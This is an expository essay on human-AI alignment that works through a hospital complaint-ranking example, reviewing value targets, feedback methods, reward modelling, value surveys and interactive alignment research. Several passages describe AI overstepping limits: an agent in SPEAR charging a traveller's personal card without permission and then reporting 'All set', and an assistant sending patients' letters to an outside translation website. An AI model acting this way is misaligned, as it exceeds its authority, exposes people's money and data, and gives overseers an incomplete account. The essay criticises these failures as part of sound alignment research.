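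The framework has the same problem, but more seriously. Shen and colleagues want AI to do what people morally ought to do, "as defined by individuals or society". But individuals often disagree with society and with each other. The hospital's managers might define urgency partly by the risk of a lawsuit, a definition few patients would accept. Value sensitive design at least has a procedure that would make the designers notice the patients' objection. The framework counts patients among the humans whose values matter but gives no procedure for reaching them.

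A second dispute is about whether designers should start from a list of values. The chapter by Friedman, Kahn and Borning includes a table of values that often matter in system design, such as privacy, trust, autonomy, accountability and calmness. Christopher Le Dantec, Erika Poole and Susan Wyche objected in *Values as Lived Experience* (2009) that designers who begin with such a table may miss the values that people express in their own setting. For example, the woman who apologised for taking up anyone's time before mentioning chest pains valued not being a nuisance. Few designers would list that value, but it pushed her letter down the ranking.

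Part of the reply is that the list is only an aid to thinking. According to the Public Sphere Project, designers can start with a value, a technology or a context of use, so they don't have to start with the table. But the criticism also persuaded Alan Borning, one of the method's creators. He and Michael Muller wrote *Next Steps for Value Sensitive Design* (2012), which the Value Sensitive Design Lab lists among its publications. They recommended softening the claim that some values are universal, saying where each list of values comes from, and giving participants a stronger voice in published studies.

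This objection applies more strongly to Shen and colleagues than to Friedman. They start with a psychologist's theory of basic human values and add values found in the papers they reviewed. They call the second step "bottom-up", but it starts from what researchers chose to study, not from what people affected by AI said. However, they ask future researchers to build interfaces that draw out people's values as they use them. That would help with the administrator's values but not her patients', because they would never see the interface.

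The objection that there is no rule for conflicts has the most developed reply. Jessica Miller, Friedman and colleagues introduced "value dams and flows" in *Value Tensions in Design* (2007). A dam is a feature that some stakeholders, even a few, strongly oppose, and designers should avoid it. A flow is a feature that many stakeholders want, and designers should try to include it. For example, training the supplier's next model on patients' letters is a dam if a minority of patients strongly objects, and telling patients when they will get an answer is a flow if most want to know.

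This is a workable procedure for a hospital, but it favours whoever objects. Suppose some patients strongly want the assistant to read their medical records, so that it can judge their risk properly, and others strongly oppose it. Treating the opposition as a dam rules the feature out, even for patients it might make safer. Designers might avoid the conflict by letting each patient choose, which is often the best answer, but they can't do this when a single ranking has to serve everyone.

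For conflicts, Shen and colleagues suggest that future researchers use social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision, and they cite Kenneth Arrow's *Social Choice and Individual Values*. The book's best-known result is a proof that, with three or more options, no method of combining people's rankings can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions all at once. Anyone using such a method must therefore give up one of the conditions, and Shen and colleagues don't discuss which one.

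## Aligning AI to humans: choosing, collecting and building in values

Before a supplier asks nurses to rank letters, somebody has to decide whether the assistant should follow the administrator's instructions, her habits, her patients' interests or something else. Otherwise, the supplier could collect excellent data on the wrong thing. Shen and colleagues treat choosing this target as the starting point for aligning AI to humans.

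### Six possible targets

The review compares six goals that an AI could serve, taken from Iason Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), a philosopher's account of what alignment should aim at. The assistant that sorts the hospital's 200 complaints could go wrong whichever of the six it serves.

| Goal | The AI does | How it could go wrong at the hospital |
|---|---|---|
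| Instructions | what I tell it to do | The administrator asks for the urgent letters and gets those containing the word "urgent" |
| Intentions | what I mean it to do | She means to deal first with whoever might call a newspaper |
| Revealed preferences | what my behaviour shows I prefer | She opens the furious letters first because they are livelier, so the assistant moves them up |
| Desires, or informed preferences | what I would want if I were rational and informed | The supplier has to guess what a better-informed administrator would want |
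| Interests | what is objectively best for me | A short list is good for her and bad for the patients left off it |
| Values | what people morally ought to do, as individuals or society define it | Managers, nurses and patients define it differently |

Few technical researchers want an AI to follow instructions extremely literally, as *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* notes, so the first serious candidate for what an AI should follow is people's intentions. But people can state an intention clearly and still be mistaken, and an AI will also meet situations for which nobody has formed an intention. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) notes that preferences can also be misinformed, irrational or unethical. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) adds that preferences can be adaptive, meaning that people adjust them to what they expect to get. For example, a patient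 who has waited months for every previous appointment may say that she doesn't mind waiting for this one.

Shen and colleagues follow Gabriel in choosing values. They specify that these should be plural, because groups disagree and they don't want to impose one moral theory on everybody. The wording of the table gives another reason to prefer values. The other five definitions refer to "I" or "me", so they describe an AI that serves one person, while the definition based on values can also cover the patients.

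Gabriel's account of values is vague, and *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) argues that it is hard to put into practice. The paper proposes defining values as the criteria people use in making choices, excluding criteria that are merely a means to something else. A researcher using this definition can ask a nurse about a choice she made last week and what mattered to her in making it. Shen and colleagues took their definition from psychology instead.

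### Schwartz's values and the group added for AI

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz describes a value as a belief about desirable ends or ways of behaving. It holds across situations, and it guides how people choose and judge. People also rank their values, and the ranking matters when two of them compete. His theory includes 56 example values in ten types, which fall into four larger groups:

- **Self-enhancement:** achievement and power, including success, wealth and authority.
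- **Self-transcendence:** concern for other people and for nature, including honesty, equality and helpfulness.
- **Openness to change:** independence, excitement and pleasure, including freedom and creativity.
- **Conservation:** security, tradition and conformity, including social order and politeness.

The scheme has four groups of values, in which self-enhancement conflicts with self-transcendence and openness to change conflicts with conservation. Shen and colleagues matched the values in the 411 papers they reviewed to these groups. They added a fifth group for what people want from AI as a tool, made up of usability (such as convenience and adaptability) and human-likeness (such as transparency, autonomy and awareness). Their list has 69 example values, and they mark more than two dozen as absent from every paper, including loyalty, obedience, family security and protecting the environment.

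Usability is not a value in Schwartz's sense because it doesn't hold across situations. It is a quality of a tool, and people care about it only while they need the tool. It also fails the test in *What are human values*, since people want convenient software to get something else done. Human-likeness fits even worse, because it describes an AI rather than anything a person believes in, and many people don't want it. A few of the examples under the two headings are real values, but they could have gone in the original four groups. For instance, accessibility is largely a matter of equality, and autonomy belongs with independence.

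The fifth group is useful as a list of product requirements, but calling them values might lead a developer to trade honesty for convenience as though they were the same kind of thing. The main text of the 2025 version lists only Schwartz's four groups, although Shen and colleagues keep the fifth in an appendix.

The team calls many of the unstudied values important but overlooked. This is convincing for some, since an assistant that helps a hospital buy supplies could reasonably consider the environment, but less so for "an exciting life". Still, an AI may need to respect a value in people even if it has no use for that value. A scheduling assistant doesn't have to be devout, for example, but it should avoid booking a Muslim patient's scan on Eid. The taxonomy doesn't separate the values an AI should act on from those it should respect in others.

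A more basic problem is that the review uses "values" in two senses. Its chosen alignment target is what people morally ought to do, but Schwartz's theory describes what people care about, which includes wealth and "social power", defined as control over others. Shen and colleagues recognise that some human values, such as seeking power, may be undesirable in an AI. They can't use Schwartz's theory to identify which ones, because he set out to describe people's values without endorsing them.

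### Three ways to collect feedback

The review sorts the methods for finding out what people want into explicit, implicit and simulated feedback.

People give explicit feedback when they deliberately state their views through ratings, rankings, written principles, conversation, sketches or gestures. For example, a nurse might compare two orderings of the same ten letters.

With implicit feedback, developers infer a person's view from behaviour or language. If the administrator drags parking complaints to the bottom of the list every morning, the supplier may infer that she thinks parking is unimportant. Providing this data takes her no extra time, and it comes from real work, which is a big advantage over having contractors rank invented examples. But the inference could be wrong, since she may be moving those letters only because another department answers them.

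Simulated feedback comes from a program instead of people. The supplier could prompt a language model to play a nurse and have it compare 10,000 pairs of rankings overnight. This is cheap and probably good enough for catching gross mistakes, but it can't correct the model's misconceptions about nurses, because those misconceptions shaped the data. Constitutional AI combines explicit principles with simulated feedback.

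Most of these methods record preferences, although the review's stated target is values. When the nurse picks one ordering over another, she may be thinking of medical risk or may just find the layout easier to read, but her choice looks the same in the data either way. Conversation and written principles reveal more of her reasons but are harder to turn into numbers. Her view may also change as she works with the assistant.

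### Where the values enter the system

Developers can build feedback into a system at several points:

- **Training data.** Nurses write model rankings for 500 old complaints, or correct rankings that an AI has drafted.
- **Learning.** The supplier trains the model on the nurses' comparisons, either before release or continually, with feedback from live use.
- **Inference**, the stage at which a trained model produces answers. The assistant drafts five rankings, and a second program keeps the one that best fits the hospital's written rules.
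- **Customising.** A children's hospital has the supplier train the model further on its own letters, because a mild fever matters much more in a newborn than in an adult.

These overlap, since a hospital can customise an assistant through new data, further training or standing instructions. The practical difference for the hospital is who can make the change. An administrator can rewrite the instructions today and undo the change tomorrow, whereas retraining normally requires the supplier. Customising during use also raises questions about how a person and an AI agree on a task, which go beyond building values in.

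### How a comparison becomes a training signal

The learning stage is where a nurse's choice turns into arithmetic. Suppose ranking A puts the chest pains first and ranking B puts the parking charges first. She prefers A. The reward model, which has had little training so far, scores A at 1 and B at 2. The Bradley-Terry formula turns the gap between them into a prediction of her choice:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(1 − 2)) ≈ 0.27

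So the reward model gave her actual choice a 27% chance. Training measures the size of this error, called the loss, as the negative logarithm of the probability:

loss = −ln P = −ln 0.27 ≈ 1.31

A perfect prediction would have a loss of 0. Training reduces the loss by raising A's score and lowering B's, and the push on each score is 1 − P, or 0.73. If we move both scores by that much, A rises to 1.73 and B falls to 1.27. The predicted chance that she prefers A is now 0.61, and the loss drops to 0.49. The next push is weaker, at 0.39, because the prediction is better.

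Real training takes much smaller steps, and it changes the reward model's parameters rather than the two scores directly. The same parameters produce the scores of all other rankings, so those scores change too. This lets the reward model score rankings that no nurse has seen, but it can also spread a bias in a few hundred comparisons to thousands of letters.

Ranking several answers yields more data per prompt than comparing two. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so a contractor who ranks four answers supplies 6 comparisons and one who ranks nine supplies 36. These comparisons are not independent, since they all come from one person judging answers to one prompt. Ouyang and colleagues therefore trained on all the pairs from a prompt together, which made the reward model less prone to fitting the quirks of its training examples.

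The formula is a problem for anyone who wants an AI to reflect plural values. Suppose 70 of 100 people consulted prefer to rank letters by medical risk, and 30 prefer the order of arrival. The best-fitting gap between the two scores is ln(70/30), or about 0.85. The gap would be the same if all 100 people were undecided and each chose medical risk seven times out of ten, so the scores can't distinguish a mild preference that everyone shares from a lasting split between two camps. In both cases, the language model gets a higher reward for ranking by risk, which means that in the first case the 30 can lose every time. Shen and colleagues warn that training on preference data may favour majority values in this way.

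### Better screens for better comparisons

The comparisons also depend on what the rater sees. Shi (2026), in *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment*, argues that alignment researchers treat the rating screen as an implementation detail, although it affects the quality of everything that follows. The paper, written for the 2026 Barcelona workshop on bidirectional alignment, describes two recent systems that Shi helped build.

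IGC collects human ratings to train simulated agents, such as a virtual robot that learns to walk. Raters usually see two clips and choose the better one. IGC instead sorts many clips by similarity, arranges them in a circular chart and lets the rater compare two groups. If each group has five clips, one judgement can provide up to 25 pairwise comparisons. Shi reports that this reduces raters' work without lowering the quality of their ratings.

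The other system, DxHF, is for text. A language model breaks two long answers into individual factual claims, and the screen links the claims that correspond. The rater can then see, for example, that both answers give the same dose of a drug but only one mentions the side effects. This should help with the evaluation problem that Shen and colleagues identified, since people can judge more of what a model writes. However, the model that extracts the claims may leave one out. The rater is better informed, but she still only chooses between two answers, so the reward model doesn't receive her reasons.

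### Comparing models with people

Whatever method developers use, they need to check whether the finished model's values resemble people's values. In *ValueCompass*, Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024) asked both people and language models about Schwartz's 56 values. They surveyed 112 people in seven countries, who each rated how far they agreed that an AI assistant should align with each value when helping with one of four activities: collaborative writing, education, public-sector finance or healthcare. Five models answered eight differently worded prompts per value, and the team averaged the answers.

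They converted the averages into "agree" or "disagree" and compared people with models using a measure called F1. Because the team counted disagreement as the result to detect, F1 here works out as:

F1 = 2 × (values both reject) / (values people reject + values the model rejects)

A score of 1 means that both reject exactly the same values. The best model, a version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 0.529 across countries, and the worst, GPT-4o mini, averaged 0.405. All five models scored lowest for India, between 0.235 and 0.345.

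These scores make agreement look lower than it is. If people reject 10 of the 56 values, a model rejects 20, and 8 are on both lists, F1 is 16/30, or 0.53, which is about what the best model scored. The two agree on 42 of the 56 values, but F1 doesn't count the 34 that both accept. F1 also tends to fall when rejections are rare. If the Indian participants rejected few values, this could explain part of their low score.

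The sample is also small. Only four people answered for each combination of country and activity, so 16 people represent India. People and models also may not have answered the same question. The survey form let people mark a value as irrelevant, but the sample prompt in the appendix offers only degrees of agreement and disagreement, and it asks the model to suppose that it comes from a given country. If the team used that prompt as printed, a model could not mark national security as irrelevant to co-writing an essay. National security is one of the study's main examples of a value that people endorsed and models rejected.

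The participants' written comments may be the most useful part of the study. Many thought that values such as wealth, devoutness and enjoying life were irrelevant to AI, and a common explanation was "AI is robots". Twenty-eight said that AI should stay subordinate to humans, and 27 mentioned fairness or bias. Participants also wanted AI to be neutral and free of opinions and emotions, which is more evidence against assuming that people generally value human-likeness in AI.

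### Stated values and chosen actions

A model's answers to a survey may not predict what it does. Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, tested this by comparing the values models state with the actions they select. They combined 12 countries with 11 topics, such as health, work and religion, into 132 scenarios. For each scenario and each of the 56 values, they generated one action that expresses the value and one that goes against it, 14,784 in total. Two experts chose the prompt that generated the actions, and 27 people with relevant cultural backgrounds checked a sample of 90.

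Each of seven models then rated its agreement with a value in a scenario and separately picked one of the two actions. In one case, a model disagreed with the value of social power in a workplace scenario set in India but chose to make decisions for the team and enforce its own deadlines.

GPT-4o mini did best, with a mean F1 of 0.564, and GPT-3.5 Turbo did worst, with 0.179. Shen and colleagues call the gaps "alarming", but by their own count, stated value and chosen action disagreed in only 14% to 19% of the 7,392 pairs per model. The two measures also rank the models differently. GPT-4o had fewer mismatches than GPT-4o mini (14.2% against 15.5%) but a lower F1 (about 0.49).

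Both measures are misleading. The models agreed with most values, and F1 understates their consistency because it ignores this shared agreement. The mismatch rate overstates it, since a model that agreed with every value and always picked the agreeing action would score perfectly. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, is a reasonable compromise. Calculated from the published figures, it is roughly 0.47 for GPT-4o mini and 0.14 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the better model is moderately consistent and the older one barely consistent. In 1,385 of its 1,421 mismatches, GPT-3.5 Turbo stated disagreement with a value and then picked the action that expressed it. This looks more like a habit of picking agreeable-sounding options than a conflict between principle and conduct.

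Some of the mismatches may not be inconsistencies. One model endorsed loyalty in a religious setting in the United States and then picked the action of publicly criticising group members it disagreed with, which a loyal person might well do. In Schwartz's theory people rank their values, so someone can sincerely value loyalty and still put honesty first, but the test considers one value at a time. The "actions" are also only written descriptions. Choosing a sentence about enforcing deadlines is different from enforcing them, so the results may not carry over to an AI agent with access to the team's calendar.

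Developers still have good reason to check a model's behaviour as well as its stated values. Newer measurements don't always cover both. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) describes a method that gives models questions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international questionnaire, and converts their answers into a profile over Schwartz's ten value types. The profile makes it easier to compare a model with a country's population, but it consists entirely of stated values. A hospital that used it to choose an assistant would also need to check how the assistant ranks real letters.

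## Specification, process and evaluation alignment while a person uses an AI

Interactive alignment is the alignment a person and an AI reach during use rather than in training. For example, a hospital administrator may need an assistant to find the medical complaints today and, next week, the ones about to miss a legal deadline. A supplier can train the assistant on nurses' comparisons for months and still not know which she wants, so she and the assistant have to settle this while she works. Terry, Kulkarni, Wattenberg, Dixon and Morris, whose definition of alignment Shen and colleagues adopted, divide interactive alignment into specification alignment (agreeing on what to produce), process alignment (agreeing on how) and evaluation alignment (helping the user check the result). The later version of their paper is titled *Interactive AI Alignment* (2023). Terry and Morris also co-wrote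 the bidirectional framework.

### Norman's two gulfs

The scheme builds on an idea that the cognitive scientist Donald Norman and his colleagues developed in the 1980s. A user faces a gulf of execution when she knows what she wants but not how to make the system do it. She faces a gulf of evaluation when she can't tell what the system has done or whether it was what she wanted. For example, a spreadsheet user may not find the command that sorts by date, and afterwards she may not know whether it sorted every row or only the visible ones. A clearly labelled button narrows the first gulf, and a message that 200 rows were sorted narrows the second.

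With an AI, the administrator no longer has to find the command, but she has to convey her aim to the system and may want a say in how it does the work. Terry and colleagues therefore split the gulf of execution into a specification gulf and a process gulf. They also replace the gulf of evaluation with a validation gulf, because checking several hundred lines of code generated in seconds is much harder than reading a display.

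Developers can narrow any of these gulfs by improving the model or the interface. For example, instruction tuning narrowed the specification gulf, as did programs that asked users clarifying questions before starting a task.

### Agreeing on what to produce

Terry and colleagues define specification alignment as a loop. The user states a goal or the AI infers one, the user checks that the AI has interpreted it correctly, and they refine it until the match is good enough. The definition covers only how well the AI interprets the goal, not how well it carries it out. An image generator that paints a clumsy picture containing everything the user asked for therefore has good specification alignment.

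The assistant that ranked complaints by anger failed at this stage because the administrator wanted them ranked by medical risk but never said so. An interface could catch this mistake before sorting starts by having the assistant show her two real letters, the furious one about parking and the apologetic one about chest pains, and ask which should come first. She would answer in seconds. She might also see a solicitor's letter with a Friday deadline and realise that she hasn't decided where legal deadlines belong, so the assistant would learn her goal while she was still working it out.

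It is probably better to show letters to her than a summary such as "I will sort by medical risk", because a model can produce that sentence and still rank the letters partly by tone.

The AI doesn't always have to ask before acting. GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, offers code straight away because the programmer can ignore a bad suggestion. But Terry and colleagues want the user to check the plan first if the actions are expensive, dangerous or impossible to undo. For example, sending 200 replies is harder to undo than sorting complaints.

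*SPEAR* gives the example of an AI agent that books travel. A user at Columbia University asks for an "affordable and convenient" flight to a conference near Washington. The agent proposes a flight from LaGuardia for under $400, leaving between 9 a.m. and 6 p.m. The user replies that JFK is fine if it saves at least $100. She probably hadn't thought of that rule when she typed the request.

This raises a problem for the idea of confirming the user's intention, because she may not have one yet. Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning*, point out that forming an intention is a stage in Norman's own model of interaction, but that most designers have taken it for granted. They could afford to when the options were a button for bold and a button for italics. A language model accepts any request at all, so the user has to imagine what she wants and what the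 model could do with it. Subramonyam and colleagues call the distance between her initial idea and a good prompt the gulf of envisioning, and they find three gaps in it:

- **The capability gap.** She doesn't know how to set up the task so that the model can do it. Asking for a one-page summary of two pages leaves open what to keep and what to drop.
- **The instruction gap.** She knows what she wants but can't phrase it so that the model responds as intended. Small changes in wording can produce quite different answers.
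- **The intentionality gap.** She has skipped the planning that she would have done if she were writing the text herself, so she has no picture of a good result to compare the output with.

The main example is a retirement toast for a friend called Taylor. The prompt "Write a toast for Taylor" will produce a usable but generic toast. A better prompt would mention the friendship, the length, the humour and the golf, but writing it requires the user to do some of the thinking she hoped to avoid.

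Subramonyam and colleagues argue against accepting the generic toast and improving it. They say people get stuck on the first draft they see and make small changes to it instead of considering a different one. This fits an older study they cite of artists drawing still lifes, in which those who handled and rearranged the objects more produced drawings that experts judged more original. However, the artists chose how much to explore, and better artists may simply explore more.

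*Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (Subramonyam and colleagues) combines cognitive theory with a close look at three tools (ChatGPT, the art program Spellburst and the code editor Cursor) and a search for common design patterns in 12 systems. The patterns include showing several outputs at once and suggesting ideas for prompts. The paper gives good reasons to think that such features help, but it includes no experiment of its own and doesn't estimate how much they help. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) discusses the same gulf and concludes that narrowing it requires both interfaces that make models easier to guide and models that understand their users better.

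### Controlling how the AI works

Terry and colleagues divide process alignment into two components. Means alignment is about whether the AI's method is acceptable, for instance safe, affordable and consistent with human values. Control alignment is about whether the user has a practical way to change the method.

An assistant can produce a perfect result by an unacceptable method. Suppose eleven of the complaints are in Polish. The assistant pastes them into a free translation website, reads the translations and ranks all 200 letters exactly as a senior nurse would. The administrator would find no mistake in the list, but an outside company now has descriptions of eleven patients' illnesses. One remedy is for the interface to list the steps before the work starts and stop for permission before any letter leaves the hospital's systems.

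In *SPEAR*, Long and Chilton describe a similar failure involving money. An agent tries to book a flight with the company's payment account, finds that the account has expired, uses the traveller's saved personal card instead and reports, "Your flight is booked. All set." The agent treated permission to book as permission to choose who pays. Long and Chilton conclude that an agent's decision to act, ask or pause should depend on the limits of its authority as well as on how uncertain it is. This seems right, and it keeps the number of interruptions down. The administrator would not want to approve the reading of each of 200 letters, but she would want to be asked once about the translation website.

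Control is harder to provide because an AI may work in a way that no person would. A common type of image generator starts with random noise and gradually turns it into a picture, which is not how anyone paints. Terry and colleagues call this difference the process gulf. A nurse who sorts letters looks for symptoms, and a colleague could ask her to pay less attention to tone. The assistant performs a huge number of numerical operations, none of which is labeled "anger". Researchers needed considerable effort to explain how even a one-layer network does modular arithmetic, in which five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock.

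Terry and colleagues propose a surrogate process. The AI produces its output as usual, then another system uses the request and the output to construct a different way of getting the same result, made of steps that the user understands and can edit. Their example is a programming tool by Liu and colleagues, in which an AI writes code from a request in ordinary language. The tool turns the code into pseudocode, a readable outline of the program. The user edits the outline, and the tool regenerates the code to match.

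For the complaints, the surrogate could be a points table that reproduces the ranking. If the assistant had sorted by anger, the table might give 40 points for capital letters, 5 for a symptom and minus 10 for an apology. The administrator would see why the woman with chest pains came 140th, and could then delete the points for capitals, raise those for symptoms and sort again.

However, the table is not the process the assistant actually used, and Terry and colleagues accept that a surrogate may lose some fidelity. Suppose the table correctly places 180 letters and misplaces 20, including one from a man whose story suggests a stroke although he names no symptom. If the hospital sorts by the edited table, the administrator has real control but loses the assistant's judgement, which caught the stroke. If the hospital gives the table to the assistant as an instruction, she keeps that judgement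 but can't be sure that her edit had the effect she wanted. Liu and colleagues' tool mostly avoids this choice because the regenerated code is itself a program that the user can run and test.

A simpler approach is to show people the agent's plan. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 participants. An agent based on a language model helped them with six everyday tasks of varying risk, such as booking a flight or paying a credit card bill. It wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out in a simulated environment. The researchers studied what happened when users took part in planning and execution.

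Users could repair imperfect plans and correct errors during execution, which improved the results. But being involved didn't teach them when to trust the agent. He et al. think this is probably because plausible plans misled people into trusting an agent that was wrong. Involvement also took a lot of mental effort and made people less confident in their decisions, and in some tasks their changes made the plan worse. The researchers therefore recommend fitting the amount of involvement to the task and the user.

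The finding about trust makes sense for the hospital too. A plan to "open the letters, assess the medical risk of each, sort by risk" looks sensible, but it doesn't reveal that the assistant misreads handwriting, because a plan lists the steps without showing how well the agent will perform them. The participants had none of their own money at stake, so they may have checked less carefully than they would at home. Agents have also become much better at planning since the study, so users would now have fewer plans to repair, but the bad ones would probably look just as plausible.

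### Checking the result

Terry and colleagues originally called the remaining part "evaluation support" and later renamed it "evaluation alignment". The older name is more accurate. In the older text, they explain that this part is about software helping the user judge the output against her goals, which she has to do before the task is complete, and not about aligning the AI or its actions. The new name matches the names of the other two parts but makes it less clear who is aligning with what.

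They distinguish verification support, which helps a user check that the output meets her goals, from comprehension support, which helps her understand it. Comprehension is more demanding. An AI that writes a to-do-list app can add comments to the code, summarise the code, draw a diagram of its parts or run the app. Running the app lets the user verify it without understanding the code, although a few minutes of use won't reveal every fault.

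The assistant that read "breath" as "bread" was ranking by the right criterion and using an acceptable method. The administrator missed the error because the dozen letters she checked were all typed. A random dozen would have been only slightly better. Thirty of the 200 letters were scans, so about 13% of random dozens would contain no scans, and the average dozen would contain fewer than two, which the assistant may have read correctly.

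The interface could choose a better sample, taking half of it from the scans and several letters from the bottom of the list, where a misread emergency would end up. It could also show the sentence that determined each letter's rank next to the image of the handwriting. Anyone who sees "I am short of bread" beside the original will notice the misreading in seconds. This is verification support, and it works because the administrator reads handwriting well. It would not help her judge whether the assistant was right to rank a rash above a fever. She would need a nurse for that.

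The travel agent in *SPEAR* also shows how little a success message can tell the user. "Your flight is confirmed" is true but doesn't help her check the booking. A better message would state that the flight costs $350 and arrives at 12:30 p.m., half an hour after her deadline, and would include a button to find an earlier flight. The added details would narrow Norman's gulf of evaluation, and the button would narrow his gulf of execution.

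By the standard of *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, a model fails evaluation alignment if users cannot verify its answers, even when those answers are correct. These users would accept a wrong answer just as readily and discover the error only afterwards.

### Criteria that change during grading

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) found that checking the output changes the user's goal, although the scheme so far suggests that she settles her goal at the start and checks the output against it at the end. The paper presents EvalGen, a tool for developers who have too many AI outputs to read. GPT-4 suggests criteria, such as a word limit, and writes several candidate checks for each one. A check is either a short program or a prompt that asks another model to judge the output. Meanwhile, the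 developer marks a sample of outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the checks that best match those marks.

Nine practitioners who had built products with language models used the tool for up to 40 minutes each while thinking aloud. Their starting task was to grade GPT-3.5 Turbo's attempts to pick out up to three well-known people, companies or other entities from each of 100 tweets. At least five changed their criteria as they graded, adding criteria when they met a new kind of bad answer and reinterpreting the ones they had. Two participants at first rejected any answer that included something other than a proper noun, but after reading more answers, both wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns. One participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Another twice marked an answer as bad just to be consistent with earlier marks.

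People need criteria to grade outputs, but they discover their criteria by grading, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. The two participants who graded some outputs before choosing any criteria found this very useful, and another participant, who had not done so, suggested making everyone look at 20 examples first.

The same criterion could mean different things to different participants. All nine wanted no hashtags in the answers, but one meant that #Nike should not produce the entity Nike at all, while another only wanted the symbol removed. Both received the same check for the # character, which suited only the second participant. When asked whether the checks matched their grades, the nine gave scores from 1 to 6 on a seven-point scale, with an average of 3.8.

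The team also compared EvalGen with SPADE, an automatic tool that chooses criteria without asking anyone. They used 84 summaries of doctor-patient calls and 100 product descriptions, all generated by GPT-3.5 Turbo.

| Outputs | Tool | Checks | Bad outputs caught | Good outputs wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | EvalGen | 3 | 33% | 10% |
| Medical | SPADE | 5 | 33% | 10% |
| Product | EvalGen | 4 | 73% | 39% |
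| Product | SPADE | 9 | 49% | 39% |

Human input clearly helped with the product descriptions. But the researchers chose EvalGen's criteria themselves, and two of them had also graded every output to set the right answers, an advantage most users would not have. Those grades were fixed in advance, so the test doesn't show how the tool copes with drift. Both tools also missed two-thirds of the bad medical summaries, in a set where one common fault was revealing personal information.

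Drift in people's criteria is a problem for any method that collects judgements once and treats them as what people want. A contractor's fiftieth comparison may follow a different standard from the first. Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria would settle with more time, because participants adjusted them to the outputs they saw, and a new model produces new outputs. However, their 40-minute sessions were too short to establish this. The study also involved only nine developers grading tweets, so its findings may not apply in a setting like a hospital, although teachers are known to revise their marking schemes in much the same way.

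It is hard to tell whether a changed criterion is an improvement. Suppose the administrator notices three complaints about missed medication on the same ward in the assistant's ranking. Each is minor, but together they suggest a dangerous ward, so she decides that repeated complaints should rank higher. She has learned something about her own goal. But if the assistant often ranks one serious letter too low and she decides that "most of the serious ones near the top" is good enough, she may only be getting used to its mistakes. The participants who relaxed "all" to "most" could have been doing either. When a user changes a criterion, a tool could at least show her earlier grades and ask her to grade the same items again, so that she notices if she has lowered the standard.

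### What the three parts add to the two directions

Each part can involve a change on both sides. At the hospital, the changes might look like this:

| Part | The assistant or its interface | The administrator |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Asks about two hard letters and adopts her answer | Realises that she must decide about legal deadlines |
| Process | Stops before sending letters to an outside website | Learns that it can't handle Polish by itself and calls the hospital's translator |
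| Evaluation | Shows each scan beside its transcription | Learns that it misreads handwriting and starts ranking repeated complaints higher |

The two directions of Shen and colleagues' framework describe who changes. Terry and colleagues' three parts describe what the person and the AI have failed to agree on, which is often more useful for finding a remedy. Ranking by anger and using the translation website both call for a change to the assistant, so the framework puts them in the same direction, but they need different remedies. A permission request before letters leave the hospital would not correct the ranking, and a question about two hard letters would not protect the Polish patients.

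The scheme also handles prompting better than the framework, which could place prompting in either direction. When the administrator rewrites her request and the assistant interprets it better, both have contributed to specification alignment, so the change doesn't have to be assigned to one of them.

The three parts cover a single task, so *SPEAR* adds two more to describe what happens over months of use. Adaptation covers what an agent should carry over from one task to the next. If it saves the rule about JFK and $100, the traveller may keep accepting JFK on days when a short taxi ride matters more. Recalibration covers how users update their trust, expectations and habits. Long and Chilton don't count every such change as alignment. A traveller who comes to expect the agent to remember her rule, when it can't reliably do so, has adapted to the agent but now understands it less well.

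The scheme is also narrower than the framework in that Terry and colleagues limit it to users, and mostly to one person with one AI. They want the AI's methods to respect human values, which would cover its use of the translation website, but every check they describe depends on the user noticing and objecting. If the administrator didn't mind sending letters to the website, she would approve the request for permission, and the eleven patients would never know about it.

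## What "aligning humans to AI" can mean

A hospital administrator whose AI assistant misreads handwritten complaints might start reading them herself, or she might lose interest in them because the assistant is so much better with typed ones. The phrase "aligning humans to AI" fits both adjustments, although no hospital would train its staff to ignore handwritten complaints.

Shen and colleagues use "aligning humans to AI" for changes ranging from training courses to legislation. The phrase can mean at least five things: understanding how an AI works, matching trust to its reliability, learning to work with it, changing institutions and laws, and changing one's own goals or values to fit it. These differ in who changes, what makes the change good, and who benefits.

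### Five kinds of adjustment

Someone who learns how an AI works changes her beliefs. The change is good if the new beliefs are true, which a tester can check by asking her to predict what the assistant will do with a particular letter. She and the patients whose letters she handles benefit, but the supplier may not, because a buyer who understands the handwriting problem can ask for a lower price.

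Trust is separate from understanding, since people can rely on a system sensibly without knowing how it works. If the assistant got six of the last ten scans wrong, the administrator should ignore its reading of the eleventh, whatever she knows about neural networks. Her reliance should match the system's record on that kind of task, which may mean trusting it more or less. She and her patients benefit from a good match, but a supplier usually benefits from more trust even when it isn't deserved, which is a reason to be wary of training that suppliers run.

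Learning to work with an AI changes a person's skills and habits, such as knowing which letters to hand over and when to take one back. The usual standard is whether the person does better with the AI than alone, which doesn't measure who benefits. If the administrator now sorts 200 letters in an hour instead of a day, patients may hear back sooner, or the hospital may give her the post from two other sites and dismiss the people who used to handle it.

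When institutions change, individual users may not have to change. The hospital could have a nurse read every letter that the assistant ranks in the bottom tenth, or a parliament could make suppliers liable for faults they knew about. Patients can gain a lot from such rules without knowing that the assistant exists. There is no neutral standard for these rules, since people disagree about how much delay a bit more safety is worth.

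Changing one's goals differs from the other meanings because the only standard it meets is agreement between the person and the AI. Suppose the assistant is excellent at closing parking complaints and poor at medical ones. The administrator used to end the week by asking whether anyone ill was still waiting. Six months later, she counts the letters she has closed instead. She and the assistant now agree better, but the main beneficiary is the supplier, whose product seems to do exactly what its user wants.

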